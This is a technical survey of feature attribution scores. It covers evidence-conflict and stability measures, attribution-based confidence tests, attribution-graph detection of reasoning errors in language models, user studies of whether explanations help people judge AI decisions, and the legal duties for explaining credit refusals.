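The conflict is 0 when all the evidence is on one side and 1 when the two sides are equal. The picture with whiskers has a conflict of 2 × 1.2 / 4.2 = 0.57, and the picture with only fur and ears has a conflict of 0. With more than two classes, the method outputs the highest conflict with any rival class.

The flip margin is the amount of evidence that would have to move from the winning side to the losing side to produce a tie. With $M$ as the total of support and opposition, it is

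$$\frac{|S^+ - S^-|}{2} = \frac{M(1-C)}{2} .$$

Opoku and Banahene conclude that high conflict makes a decision easier to flip, which is true of decisions with the same total evidence. But the flip margin is half the net score, so it is 0.9 for both dog pictures and cannot add any information beyond the probability.

Conflict matters more if large scores are also less precise. Suppose every score could be wrong by the same percentage. In the worst case, support would shrink and opposition would grow by that percentage. For the picture with whiskers, an error of 43% would then cause a tie, since 3.0 × 0.57 and 1.2 × 1.43 are both about 1.7. For the other picture, the error would have to be 100%. In general, the error that causes a tie is $1-C$.

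The method also measures stability. It recalculates the scores many times, for example after retraining the model on resampled data, and records how often each feature keeps its sign. The overall stability is an average of these rates that gives more weight to features with larger scores. If fur and ears always kept their signs, the collar did so 80% of the time and whiskers 90%, the stability would be

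$$\frac{1.6 + 0.9 + 0.5\times 0.8 + 1.2\times 0.9}{4.2} = 0.95 .$$

Multiplying this by $1-C$ gives a "reliable evidence score" of 0.41.

Because support and opposition depend on how someone counts features, conflict does too. Merging ears and whiskers into "head" lowers the conflict in the first dog picture from 0.57 to 0.25, and using Denœux's offsets lowers it to 0.10.

To turn conflict into a warning, Opoku and Banahene add it to the instability (1 minus the stability). They use a separate set of cases to choose a threshold that about 90% of new cases should fall below. The table gives the results for logistic regression models on four small datasets, each reduced to two classes.

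| Dataset | Share accepted | Error rate, accepted | Error rate, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 91.3% | 0.011 | 0.226 |
| Digits (3 or 5) | 91.5% | 0.000 | 0.104 |
| Iris | 97.4% | 0.042 | 0.409 |
| Wine | 94.8% | 0.030 | 0.011 |

On the wine data, flagged cases were wrong less often than accepted ones, though only 3% of all decisions were wrong. The threshold controls how many cases the method flags, but it doesn't guarantee that those cases are more likely to be wrong.

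The output probability was an even better warning than conflict on these datasets overall. When Opoku and Banahene removed the riskiest 30% of cases for review, the average error rate among the rest fell from 0.027 to 0.003 when cases were ranked by conflict and to 0.001 when they were ranked by probability. Stability alone gave 0.011, and combining it with conflict was no better than conflict alone. Measuring stability also required 40 rounds of retraining, which took 30 to 39 times as long as fitting and scoring the model once.

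### Confident decisions with high conflict

Conflict would be more useful if it helped find errors among decisions the model is confident about. Opoku and Banahene therefore took the more confident half of each model's decisions and compared the quarter with the lowest conflict to the quarter with the highest. All the models in this table are logistic regressions.

| Task | Error rate, low conflict | Error rate, high conflict |
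|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.050 | 0.177 |
| Heart disease | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| Blood donation | 0.162 | 0.244 |
| Forest type, seven classes | 0.065 | 0.307 |
| German credit | 0.125 | 0.160 |
| Credit card default | 0.296 | 0.167 |
| Bank marketing | 0.176 | 0.007 |

In the last two tasks, confident decisions with low conflict were riskier. Opoku and Banahene suggest that the model can have a coherent but wrong account of a case, so that its features agree on the wrong answer, but they acknowledge that they have not proved this.

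The choice of baseline may also have contributed. The formula used for these models measures each feature against its average and leaves out the score of an average case. Suppose the average log-odds of a bank customer accepting an offer are −2, and some of one customer's features add 0.5 in total while the others subtract 0.5. The conflict is 1, but the model still predicts "no" with a probability of 0.88. High conflict then means only that the customer is typical, and "no" is usually correct for typical customers. Counting the −2 as evidence for "no" would lower the conflict to 0.33.

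Confidence still varies within the confident half, so the probability may explain part of the difference between high and low conflict. To check this, Opoku and Banahene trained two models to predict errors. One used the probability, along with the entropy of the attribution scores, which measures how evenly their sizes are spread over the features. The other used both of these and conflict.

They prove how much conflict can help in such a comparison. If $Z$ stands for the scores already in use and $\mu(Z,C)$ for the error rate among cases with those scores and conflict $C$, the best possible reduction in mean squared error is

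$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}\{\mu(Z,C)\mid Z\}\big] .$$

Suppose half the decisions at one level of confidence have low conflict and an error rate of 5%, and half have high conflict and an error rate of 23%. The reduction is the variance of the two rates, 0.0081. It would be the same if the rates were swapped, so conflict can help predict errors even when high conflict doesn't mean a higher error rate.

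In finance, for example, adding conflict raised the AUC from 0.562 to 0.653 for credit card default and from 0.853 to 0.922 for bank marketing, because the error model learned that low conflict was riskier. The largest gain was 0.144, on Magic Telescope, a dataset for telling gamma rays from other particles. The gain was only 0.001 for heart disease, and the AUC fell by 0.011 for blood donation.

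Opoku and Banahene recommend a check called ScopeGate before anyone uses high conflict as a reason for review. The check measures whether errors tend to have higher conflict in labelled cases that were not used to build the model or the review rule. It then shuffles the errors among the cases many times to measure how often chance produces an equally strong association. Opoku and Banahene trust the result only if the sample contains at least 20 errors, 20 correct decisions and 25 cases in each quarter of the conflict range.

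They ran this check on six of the tasks above and ten further datasets. Only Magic Telescope and Electricity, a dataset on electricity prices, passed every time. Conflict did not improve the AUC on Electricity, so Magic Telescope was the only one of the 16 datasets that passed consistently and where conflict also improved error prediction. On Magic Telescope, reviewing the 30% of confident decisions with the highest conflict reduced the error rate among the rest from 12.4% to 6.6%. The same rule raised the error rate on a census dataset about income. Low confidence was the best single score for ranking errors on eight of the ten further datasets.

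Opoku and Banahene tested logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting, but no neural networks. They tested random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, on the four small datasets. In those tests, the average error rate was 0.004 for the quarter with the lowest conflict and 0.098 for the quarter with the highest. The mathematics applies to any signed scores, but these experiments are not evidence that conflict predicts a neural network's errors. The closest evidence for that comes from Huang and colleagues, who found that Dempster-Shafer conflict helped detect answers that did not match an image.

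### Whether the answer survives changes to its main features

Attribution scores can also guide a direct test of how fragile a neural network's answer is. In 2019 Jha, Raj and colleagues, in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, proposed changing the features that matter most and counting how often the answer stays the same. Changing pixels at random would be less informative, because most pixels hardly affect the answer. The method has four steps:

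1. Calculate an attribution score $A_j$ for each feature $x_j$, using a method such as integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.
2. Give each feature a probability of being changed:

$$P_j = \frac{|A_j/x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k/x_k|} .$$

3. Make many copies of the input, setting features to their baseline values with these probabilities.
4. Report the share of copies for which the network gives the original answer.

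Dividing the score by the feature's value gives the feature's contribution per unit, which approximates the slope if the network is close to linear. In the dog-and-cat layer, these ratios are the sizes of the weights. For the picture with whiskers, the probabilities of losing each feature are 0.25 for fur, 0.19 for ears, 0.31 for the collar and 0.25 for whiskers. If the features change independently, the answer becomes "cat" in the roughly 8% of copies that keep the whiskers but lose the fur and at least one of the other two dog features. The picture with only fur and ears never becomes "cat", because nothing in it favours "cat".

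Jha and colleagues tested the method on networks that classify images. For a network trained on handwritten digits, confidence was above 0.85 on 70% of ordinary digits, 26% of images of letters, and 19% of pictures of clothing. Confidence and accuracy both fell as they rotated the digits.

Another test used photographs altered to fool the network. The network answered "banana" when a picture of a banana was added to a photograph of a yawl, a type of sailing boat. Masking the 4% of the image with the highest attribution often changed the answer back to "yawl". Masking the original photograph in the same way did not change the answer.

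The method needs no training data or second model. But these experiments mostly used unfamiliar or manipulated images, where a wrong answer often depends on a few features. An ordinary mistake may depend on features spread over the whole image, so removing several of them might not change the answer. A threshold of 0.85 would also have flagged 30% of the ordinary digits.

*TEFL* (2022) applies the idea to models that manage 6G mobile networks. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers using it to monitor machines in operation, but notes that developers would have to justify assuming that the attribution scores are accurate. It also expects such a system to need a separate check on whether its surroundings are suitable.

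*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) judges explanations with a similar count. It estimates the share of changes, up to a chosen size, that leave the prediction the same. For one explanation of a vision transformer's prediction, a strict guarantee that no change would alter the prediction held only up to a size of two. The share is also informative for larger changes, because it can show that the prediction usually stays the same even if some changes alter it.

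### Wrong reasoning steps in attribution graphs

A single number discards most of the information about how features combined to produce an answer. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) instead trained a classifier to detect errors from whole attribution graphs, a method they call Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV).

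They used it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the model solved problems step by step. For the last token of each step, they built a graph of transcoder features, pruned it, and summarised it in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly they activated, which layers they were in and how densely they were connected. The summary also included the probability of the most likely next token. They then trained a gradient boosting classifier on labelled steps to detect errors from these summaries.

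The tasks were evaluating true-or-false expressions, arithmetic, and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled each step as correct or incorrect. For true-or-false expressions and arithmetic, the researchers kept only labels that a program confirmed. They also discarded everything after the first error in a solution, because a later step can be a correct calculation that uses a wrong number.

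Zhao and colleagues compared CRV with ten other methods, including the highest probability and classifiers trained on the model's activations. Among those ten, the highest probability did best on true-or-false expressions, and the energy score, which combines all the logits, did best on the other two tasks.

| Task | Share of steps that were wrong | AUC, best other method | AUC, CRV | Correct steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of errors |
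|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 0.2% | 0.588 | 0.759 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.765 | 0.925 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.626 | 0.702 | 80% |

CRV was clearly better than the other methods, but it would still produce many false alarms. In 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong. To catch 114 of them, CRV would also flag about 3,700 correct steps, so only 3% of the flagged steps would be wrong.

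The signs of error also differed between tasks. The next table gives CRV's AUC when the researchers trained the classifier on one task and tested it on another.

| Training task | Tested on true-or-false | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

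The classifier trained on true-or-false expressions did worse than guessing on GSM8K. Training on all three tasks together mostly solved the problem, but this requires labelled examples of each task.

The connections in the graph mattered less than the features themselves. For arithmetic, leaving out the numbers that describe the connections lowered the AUC from 0.925 to 0.909, while leaving out activation and influence lowered it to 0.883. The results show that attribution graphs contain signs of errors, but they don't show that wrong steps have weak or conflicting support, because the summary doesn't total support and opposition separately.

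Zhao and colleagues used the graph to correct an error in two cases. In the first, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. CRV flagged this step, and the graph showed an unusually active multiplication feature. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. In the second case, they strengthened a multiplication feature, and the model's answer to −(5 + 4 × 9) changed from −42 to the correct −41. These examples suggest that the features contributed to the errors, but Zhao and colleagues describe them as exploratory, and two selected cases cannot show how often such repairs would work.

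CRV takes far more computation than the other methods, and its developers do not propose it for everyday use. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried CRV on a related problem, detecting written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. CRV ran out of memory on two of four datasets. On a third, TruthfulQA, they measured its accuracy at 68%, compared with 78% for their new method, which builds graphs for only a few selected tokens in each sentence.

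Attention between tokens is a source of information that takes less compute to obtain. Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo (2026), in *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning*, compared the strength of each attention link with the strength of the links around it. They added the results to the inputs of four existing error detectors, which increased the time for a model's forward pass by 18% on average. Every detector's average score improved, and the largest gain was from 0.293 to 0.347. The detectors still failed often, since a score of 1 would mean flagging nothing in correct solutions and exactly the first wrong step in all others.

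Other studies from 2026 have looked for signs of error in different kinds of output:

- **Answers from retrieved documents:** *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers per dataset. The correct answers had deeper attribution graphs with more evenly spread contributions, while a few nodes dominated the graphs of the incorrect ones.
- **Computer code:** *CodeCircuit* (2026) builds a graph for each line of code. Its summary of each graph includes the influence of the error nodes.
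- **False statements:** *HalluSAE* (2026) found that features were better at detecting false statements when researchers selected them by their support for the wrong word minus their support for the correct one. Considering only one of the two words worked less well.

### Why a well-supported decision can be wrong

Support measures how strongly a network's features favour an answer, but features can strongly favour a wrong answer. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) describes a classifier that labelled a jay a "little blue heron". The explanation highlighted "wetland habitat", and most training pictures of little blue herons showed them in wetlands.

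Suppose the wetland contributed +3 to the log-odds of "heron" over "jay", blue feathers contributed +1, and nothing counted against "heron". The probability of "heron" would be 0.98 and the conflict 0. The answer might also stay the same if several patches of the image were removed, because the wetland fills most of the background. None of these measures would reveal that the decision was wrong.

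A correct decision can also have a lot of opposition. For example, prominent whiskers are more typical of cats, so a good classifier should count them against "dog" even when the animal is a dog.

No formula applied to the features alone can show whether a decision is wrong. If images of a jay and a heron produce the same activations, they get the same attribution scores and the same support value, although "heron" is right for only one of them. How often decisions with a given support value are wrong depends on how common each case is, and we can learn that error rate only from cases with known answers.

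People who use a support value to decide which answers to accept or review therefore need to check it on held-out cases. The sample must contain enough errors, which can take a lot of data when the model is accurate. If 1% of confident decisions are wrong, finding 20 errors takes about 2,000 confident decisions, or 4,000 cases if only the more confident half counts. The heart disease dataset, with 270 patients, never contained enough errors for ScopeGate. The cases must also resemble those the model will be used on, and the check must be repeated when the task or population changes.

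## Whether support scores help people understand a decision

Held-out cases can show how often decisions with a given support value are wrong, but most people who see attribution scores have to interpret the scores themselves. The evidence they need depends on their aim. A developer looking for a fault in the model has to work out what the model does in general. A doctor deciding whether to accept the model's answer has to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A loan applicant who wants to know why they were refused needs reasons that are true and useful for the next application.

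### From scores to an explanation

The fullest display is a chart with one bar per feature, which points one way if the feature supports the decision and the other way if it opposes it. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues used bars like these to show weights of evidence, along with the initial log-odds and the total. Many explanations show much less. The table shows the scores for the two dog pictures in two ways.

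| Presentation | Picture with whiskers | Picture with fur and ears only |
|---|---|---|
| Main reasons | Dog, because of the fur and ears | Dog, because of the fur and ears |
| Evidence for each option | Dog: fur 1.6, ears 0.9, collar 0.5. Cat: whiskers 1.2 | Dog: fur 1.1, ears 0.7. Cat: none |

The main reasons are the same for both pictures, so a reader can't tell that one picture contains evidence for "cat". The main reasons also leave out the collar and the sizes of the scores.

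Heat maps colour each part of the input by its score, and often give the largest score the strongest colour. If every score in the first picture were ten times smaller, such a map would look the same, but the probability of "dog" would be 0.54 instead of 0.86. A map that shows only importance also doesn't show whether the whiskers counted for or against the answer.

Adding up the scores in each region makes a map easier to read. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) did this for the eyes, nose and mouth in photographs of faces in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*. But a total can hide that some parts of a region support the decision while others oppose it, as happened when ears and whiskers were merged into "head".

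Leaving out small scores can remove the whole explanation. For inputs with many features, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest showing only the largest weights of evidence and mention Good's rule of thumb of 2 as a threshold. No feature in the first dog picture reaches 2, so this threshold would leave the display empty, even though together the features make "dog" six times as likely as "cat".

Sentences can express anything a chart can, but a language model that writes them may give reasons that don't come from the scores.

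### How people read the scores

*CoAX* (2026) studied how 20 undergraduates guessed a model's labels from attributes such as pH and sulphates. Even without seeing any scores, some estimated how strongly each attribute pushed towards a label and added up the results in their heads. Others learned which attributes usually mattered and ignored the rest. Adding up scores works badly when the list is shortened. For example, someone who sees only the scores for the fur and ears in the first dog picture would get 2.5 instead of 1.8.

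In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular healthcare professionals liked bar charts of SHAP scores and could read them quickly, but several found the labels and units unclear until someone explained them. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave heat maps the lowest average satisfaction score of the explanations they saw. One objected that the map showed which part of the image the system was using but not whether it was confident.

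Specialists also struggled. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues gave ten machine-learning practitioners a roughly 40-minute tutorial on weight of evidence. The practitioners then used weight-of-evidence explanations to answer questions about a model that sorted news articles into six categories, describing their reasoning aloud.

Seven of the ten practitioners had trouble with the initial class probabilities during the tutorial, and most ignored or misused them. Two later gave wrong answers because they confused a negative weight of evidence with a negative feature value. But seven answered accurately on questions that required explanations ruling out the categories in steps. The study had no comparison group, so it shows that practitioners can use these explanations but not that they work better than SHAP or a plain list of probabilities.

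### Predicting the model's answers

Asking people to predict a model's answer is a stricter test of their understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 200 people and a simulated classifier that labelled curves A or B. Each curve had an extra peak (for A) or valley (for B) in one short stretch, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heat map highlighted the stretch that had determined the label, but for three of the four groups, the researchers moved the highlighting so that part of it fell in the wrong place.

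Participants practised on 20 curves, seeing the classifier's answer after each guess, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Highlighting in the right place | Average correct predictions | Participants who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

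Even perfect heat maps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, while many others stayed close to chance. The maps showed participants where to look, but they still had to discover that peaks meant A and valleys meant B. When 70% or less of the highlighting was in the right place, nobody got more than 75% right. The difference in results between 100% and 85% correct highlighting was too uncertain to show whether small errors in a map matter.

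Attribution methods are usually ranked by tests of faithfulness, but a method can do better on these tests without helping anyone understand the model. Asking users whether they understand is no substitute, because 37% of the people with the worst heat maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with perfect maps. Every group had a heat map, so the experiment doesn't show how much a correct map helps compared with no map.

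### Finding a fault in the model

To find a fault, a developer has to infer the rule behind the highlighted features. Someone can predict the network's answers well without doing this. Of the 23 people who did best with perfect maps, only 12 named the right pattern, and 9 described a wrong one.

Attribution scores have helped researchers find real faults, such as a question classifier that treated the name "charles" as support for a yes-or-no answer. But researchers report the faults they find, so these cases don't show how often developers miss a fault despite having the scores, or how many faults they would have found without the scores. Researchers could test this directly by planting faults in some models and comparing developers who have the scores with developers who see only the models' answers.

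### Deciding whether to accept an answer

To test whether an explanation helps people understand a decision, researchers should compare people who see the model's answer with the explanation to people who see only the answer. Otherwise, they would credit the explanation for help that came from the answer.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used visual puzzles to measure the effect of an AI's answer separately from the effect of an explanation. Each of 27 people first solved a puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, either as a heat map or in sentences. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after people saw the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed with the answer but rose with the explanation.

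In a second experiment, 100 people solved puzzles for which the AI was right six times out of ten. People without AI got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI saw its answer either alone or with a heat map, sentences or the probability of each option. They got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, with no significant differences between the groups. A simple rule would have done better than any group, with 69.5%. It accepted the AI's answer when the two highest probabilities were far apart and otherwise kept the person's own answer.

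Written explanations did help in a third experiment, on verbal logic questions from an American law school admission test. Each group had 20 people, and the AI was again right 60% of the time. People answered 48.5% of questions correctly when they saw only the AI's answer, and 72.5% when they also saw an explanation written by a language model. They corrected 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers when they had an explanation, compared with 27.5% when they didn't. But these explanations were arguments about the question and didn't come from attribution scores. Readers can check an argument step by step, which they can't do with a heat map.

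Clinical studies are more favourable, but some of the improvement they report came from the AI's answer rather than its explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews 51 studies with clinicians, 37 of which used attribution methods. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement, 6 mixed results, 4 no effect and 1 harm. In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. In the only real-time hospital test among the eight most reliable studies, 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when they received predictions with heat maps.

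Only six studies explicitly looked at safety, for example by including cases where the AI was wrong, and their results were worse. Two found a benefit, both with explanations designed to make clinicians question the AI. Two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed 86% of the AI errors that researchers had deliberately chosen.

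Sümer and colleagues tested DeepLIFT scores with 31 medical geneticists, who diagnosed 18 photographs before and after seeing a neural network's prediction. Thirteen of them also saw a heat map and the scores for each facial region. The table gives the average change in the share of correct diagnoses.

| Network's prediction | Prediction alone | Prediction with DeepLIFT scores |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
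| Wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| All photographs | +5.6 points | +3.1 points |

The scores barely protected the geneticists from wrong predictions. The scores may have made the geneticists more cautious, since confidence fell more after a wrong prediction in the group with scores, but the groups were small.

Researchers can sometimes predict such failures. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes calculating how much an explanation could add to what people can do without it. When people had to judge whether a text such as a book review was positive or negative, most types of explanation could add almost nothing, even for a perfect reader.

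### Evidence for every option

One reason for these results may be that an explanation of the model's answer presents only one side of the case. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, in which the system shows evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the person. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the example of a skin lesion, where the system would rule out unlikely conditions and show the evidence for and against each of the rest. Separate totals of support and opposition would suit this approach.

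Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested weights of evidence with 302 people who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction and the weights of evidence for it. Another saw the same weights without the prediction, and a third saw the weights for all three prices without a prediction. The model got half of the 12 houses wrong.

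| Measure | Prediction with its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the model's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Rejected the model's answer when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

People who saw evidence for all three prices made the best decisions overall and took no longer. Their improvement over the usual design was statistically significant but small, at 0.02 on an error score that also takes into account whether people are confident only when they are right.

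The advantage may depend on how often the model is wrong. When shown evidence for every price, people accepted wrong answers less often than with the usual design, by 20.6 percentage points, but rejected right ones more often, by 6.6 points. If these rates stayed the same, the usual design would lead to fewer of these mistakes whenever the model was wrong in less than about 24% of cases. People might behave differently with a more accurate model, but a test in which the model is wrong half the time favours any design that makes people rely on it less.

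Seeing all the evidence also doesn't help when the evidence is misleading. In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. The correct answer for one house was "high", but all the evidence for "medium" was positive and there was strong evidence against "high", so everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose "medium".

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found no difference in accuracy when they compared the two approaches with 290 people. Participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Recommendations instead changed how much evidence people required before saying yes. Benk and Miller measured this threshold as

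$$c = -\tfrac12\,[Z(H)+Z(F)] ,$$

where $H$ is the share of real themes someone detects, $F$ is the share of false themes they accept, and $Z$ converts each share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Someone who detects 84% of real themes and accepts 16% of false ones has a threshold of about 0. Someone with 93% and 31% has a threshold of about −0.5. Their overall accuracy is similar, at 84% and 81% if half the themes are real, but the second person makes almost twice as many false accusations.

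All three designs with a recommendation lowered the threshold compared with no AI, by 0.19 to 0.34. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation did not significantly change the threshold, but people took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for a recommendation alone. Benk and Miller treat the lower threshold as a hidden bias, but whether it does harm depends on the task. The participants were very cautious to begin with, and a lower threshold also means missing fewer real themes.

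In emergencies, recommendations may be worth keeping. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 medical providers limited time to decide whether simulated patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The providers made better decisions when AI gave them both a summary of patient information and a recommendation than when they had no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions. But decisions with the summary alone did not differ significantly from decisions with both, and the summaries did not present weights of evidence, so the study is only indirect evidence against evaluative AI.

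*Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2024) used weights of evidence to explain predictions about what someone was trying to do. These explanations helped people make better decisions about possible illegal fishing than the alternatives tested.

### Reasons for refusing credit

These accuracy figures don't show whether the reasons given to a refused loan applicant are good, because the applicant isn't deciding whether to trust the model. Suppose a lender uses a linear model and compares each applicant with a typical approved one, whose log-odds of approval are 0.8. One applicant's scores are −1.4 for a short credit history, −0.9 for high debt, −0.3 for a missed payment and +0.8 for income. Adding these to 0.8 gives log-odds of −1.0, and the lender refuses the loan.

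Ranked by score, the main reasons for the refusal are credit history and debt. This accurately describes how the applicant fell short of the typical approved applicant. But if the applicant matched that person's debt and payment record, the log-odds would rise to 0.2 and the lender would approve the loan without any change in credit history, the top-ranked reason. The ranking also depends on the baseline. If most applicants have short credit histories, debt could rank first when the baseline is the average applicant.

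In a neural network, the scores might not predict the effect of such changes, and retraining could rank a different reason first, as in Caraker and colleagues' simulation. A lender can avoid part of this problem by rerunning the model with the proposed changes before telling the applicant that they would help.

Some legal duties concern the data used in a decision rather than the reasons for it. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) describes a Colorado law that will require banks, from 1 January 2027, to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. Banks will also have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

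A list of the highest-scoring features would not be enough to meet a duty to explain a refusal. When two records are each enough for a refusal, removing either one alone leaves the refusal in place, so both can score zero. If both records were wrong, an applicant who saw only the high-scoring features would never learn of the errors.

Federal lending rules also raise the question of discrimination. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* describes changes published in April 2026 by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. Under the revised rules, a seemingly neutral criterion counts as discriminatory only if it stands in for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. Conditional Shapley values might reveal that a model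 uses neighbourhood as a proxy for race, but no attribution score can show what the lender intended.

Whether attribution scores satisfy American and European legal duties to give reasons depends on how those duties are worded. If a lender must name the factors that counted most, it needs something like a ranking of scores, and it would have to justify the baseline used to compute them. If it must explain what would have changed the decision, it needs the result of an intervention, which a ranking doesn't provide.
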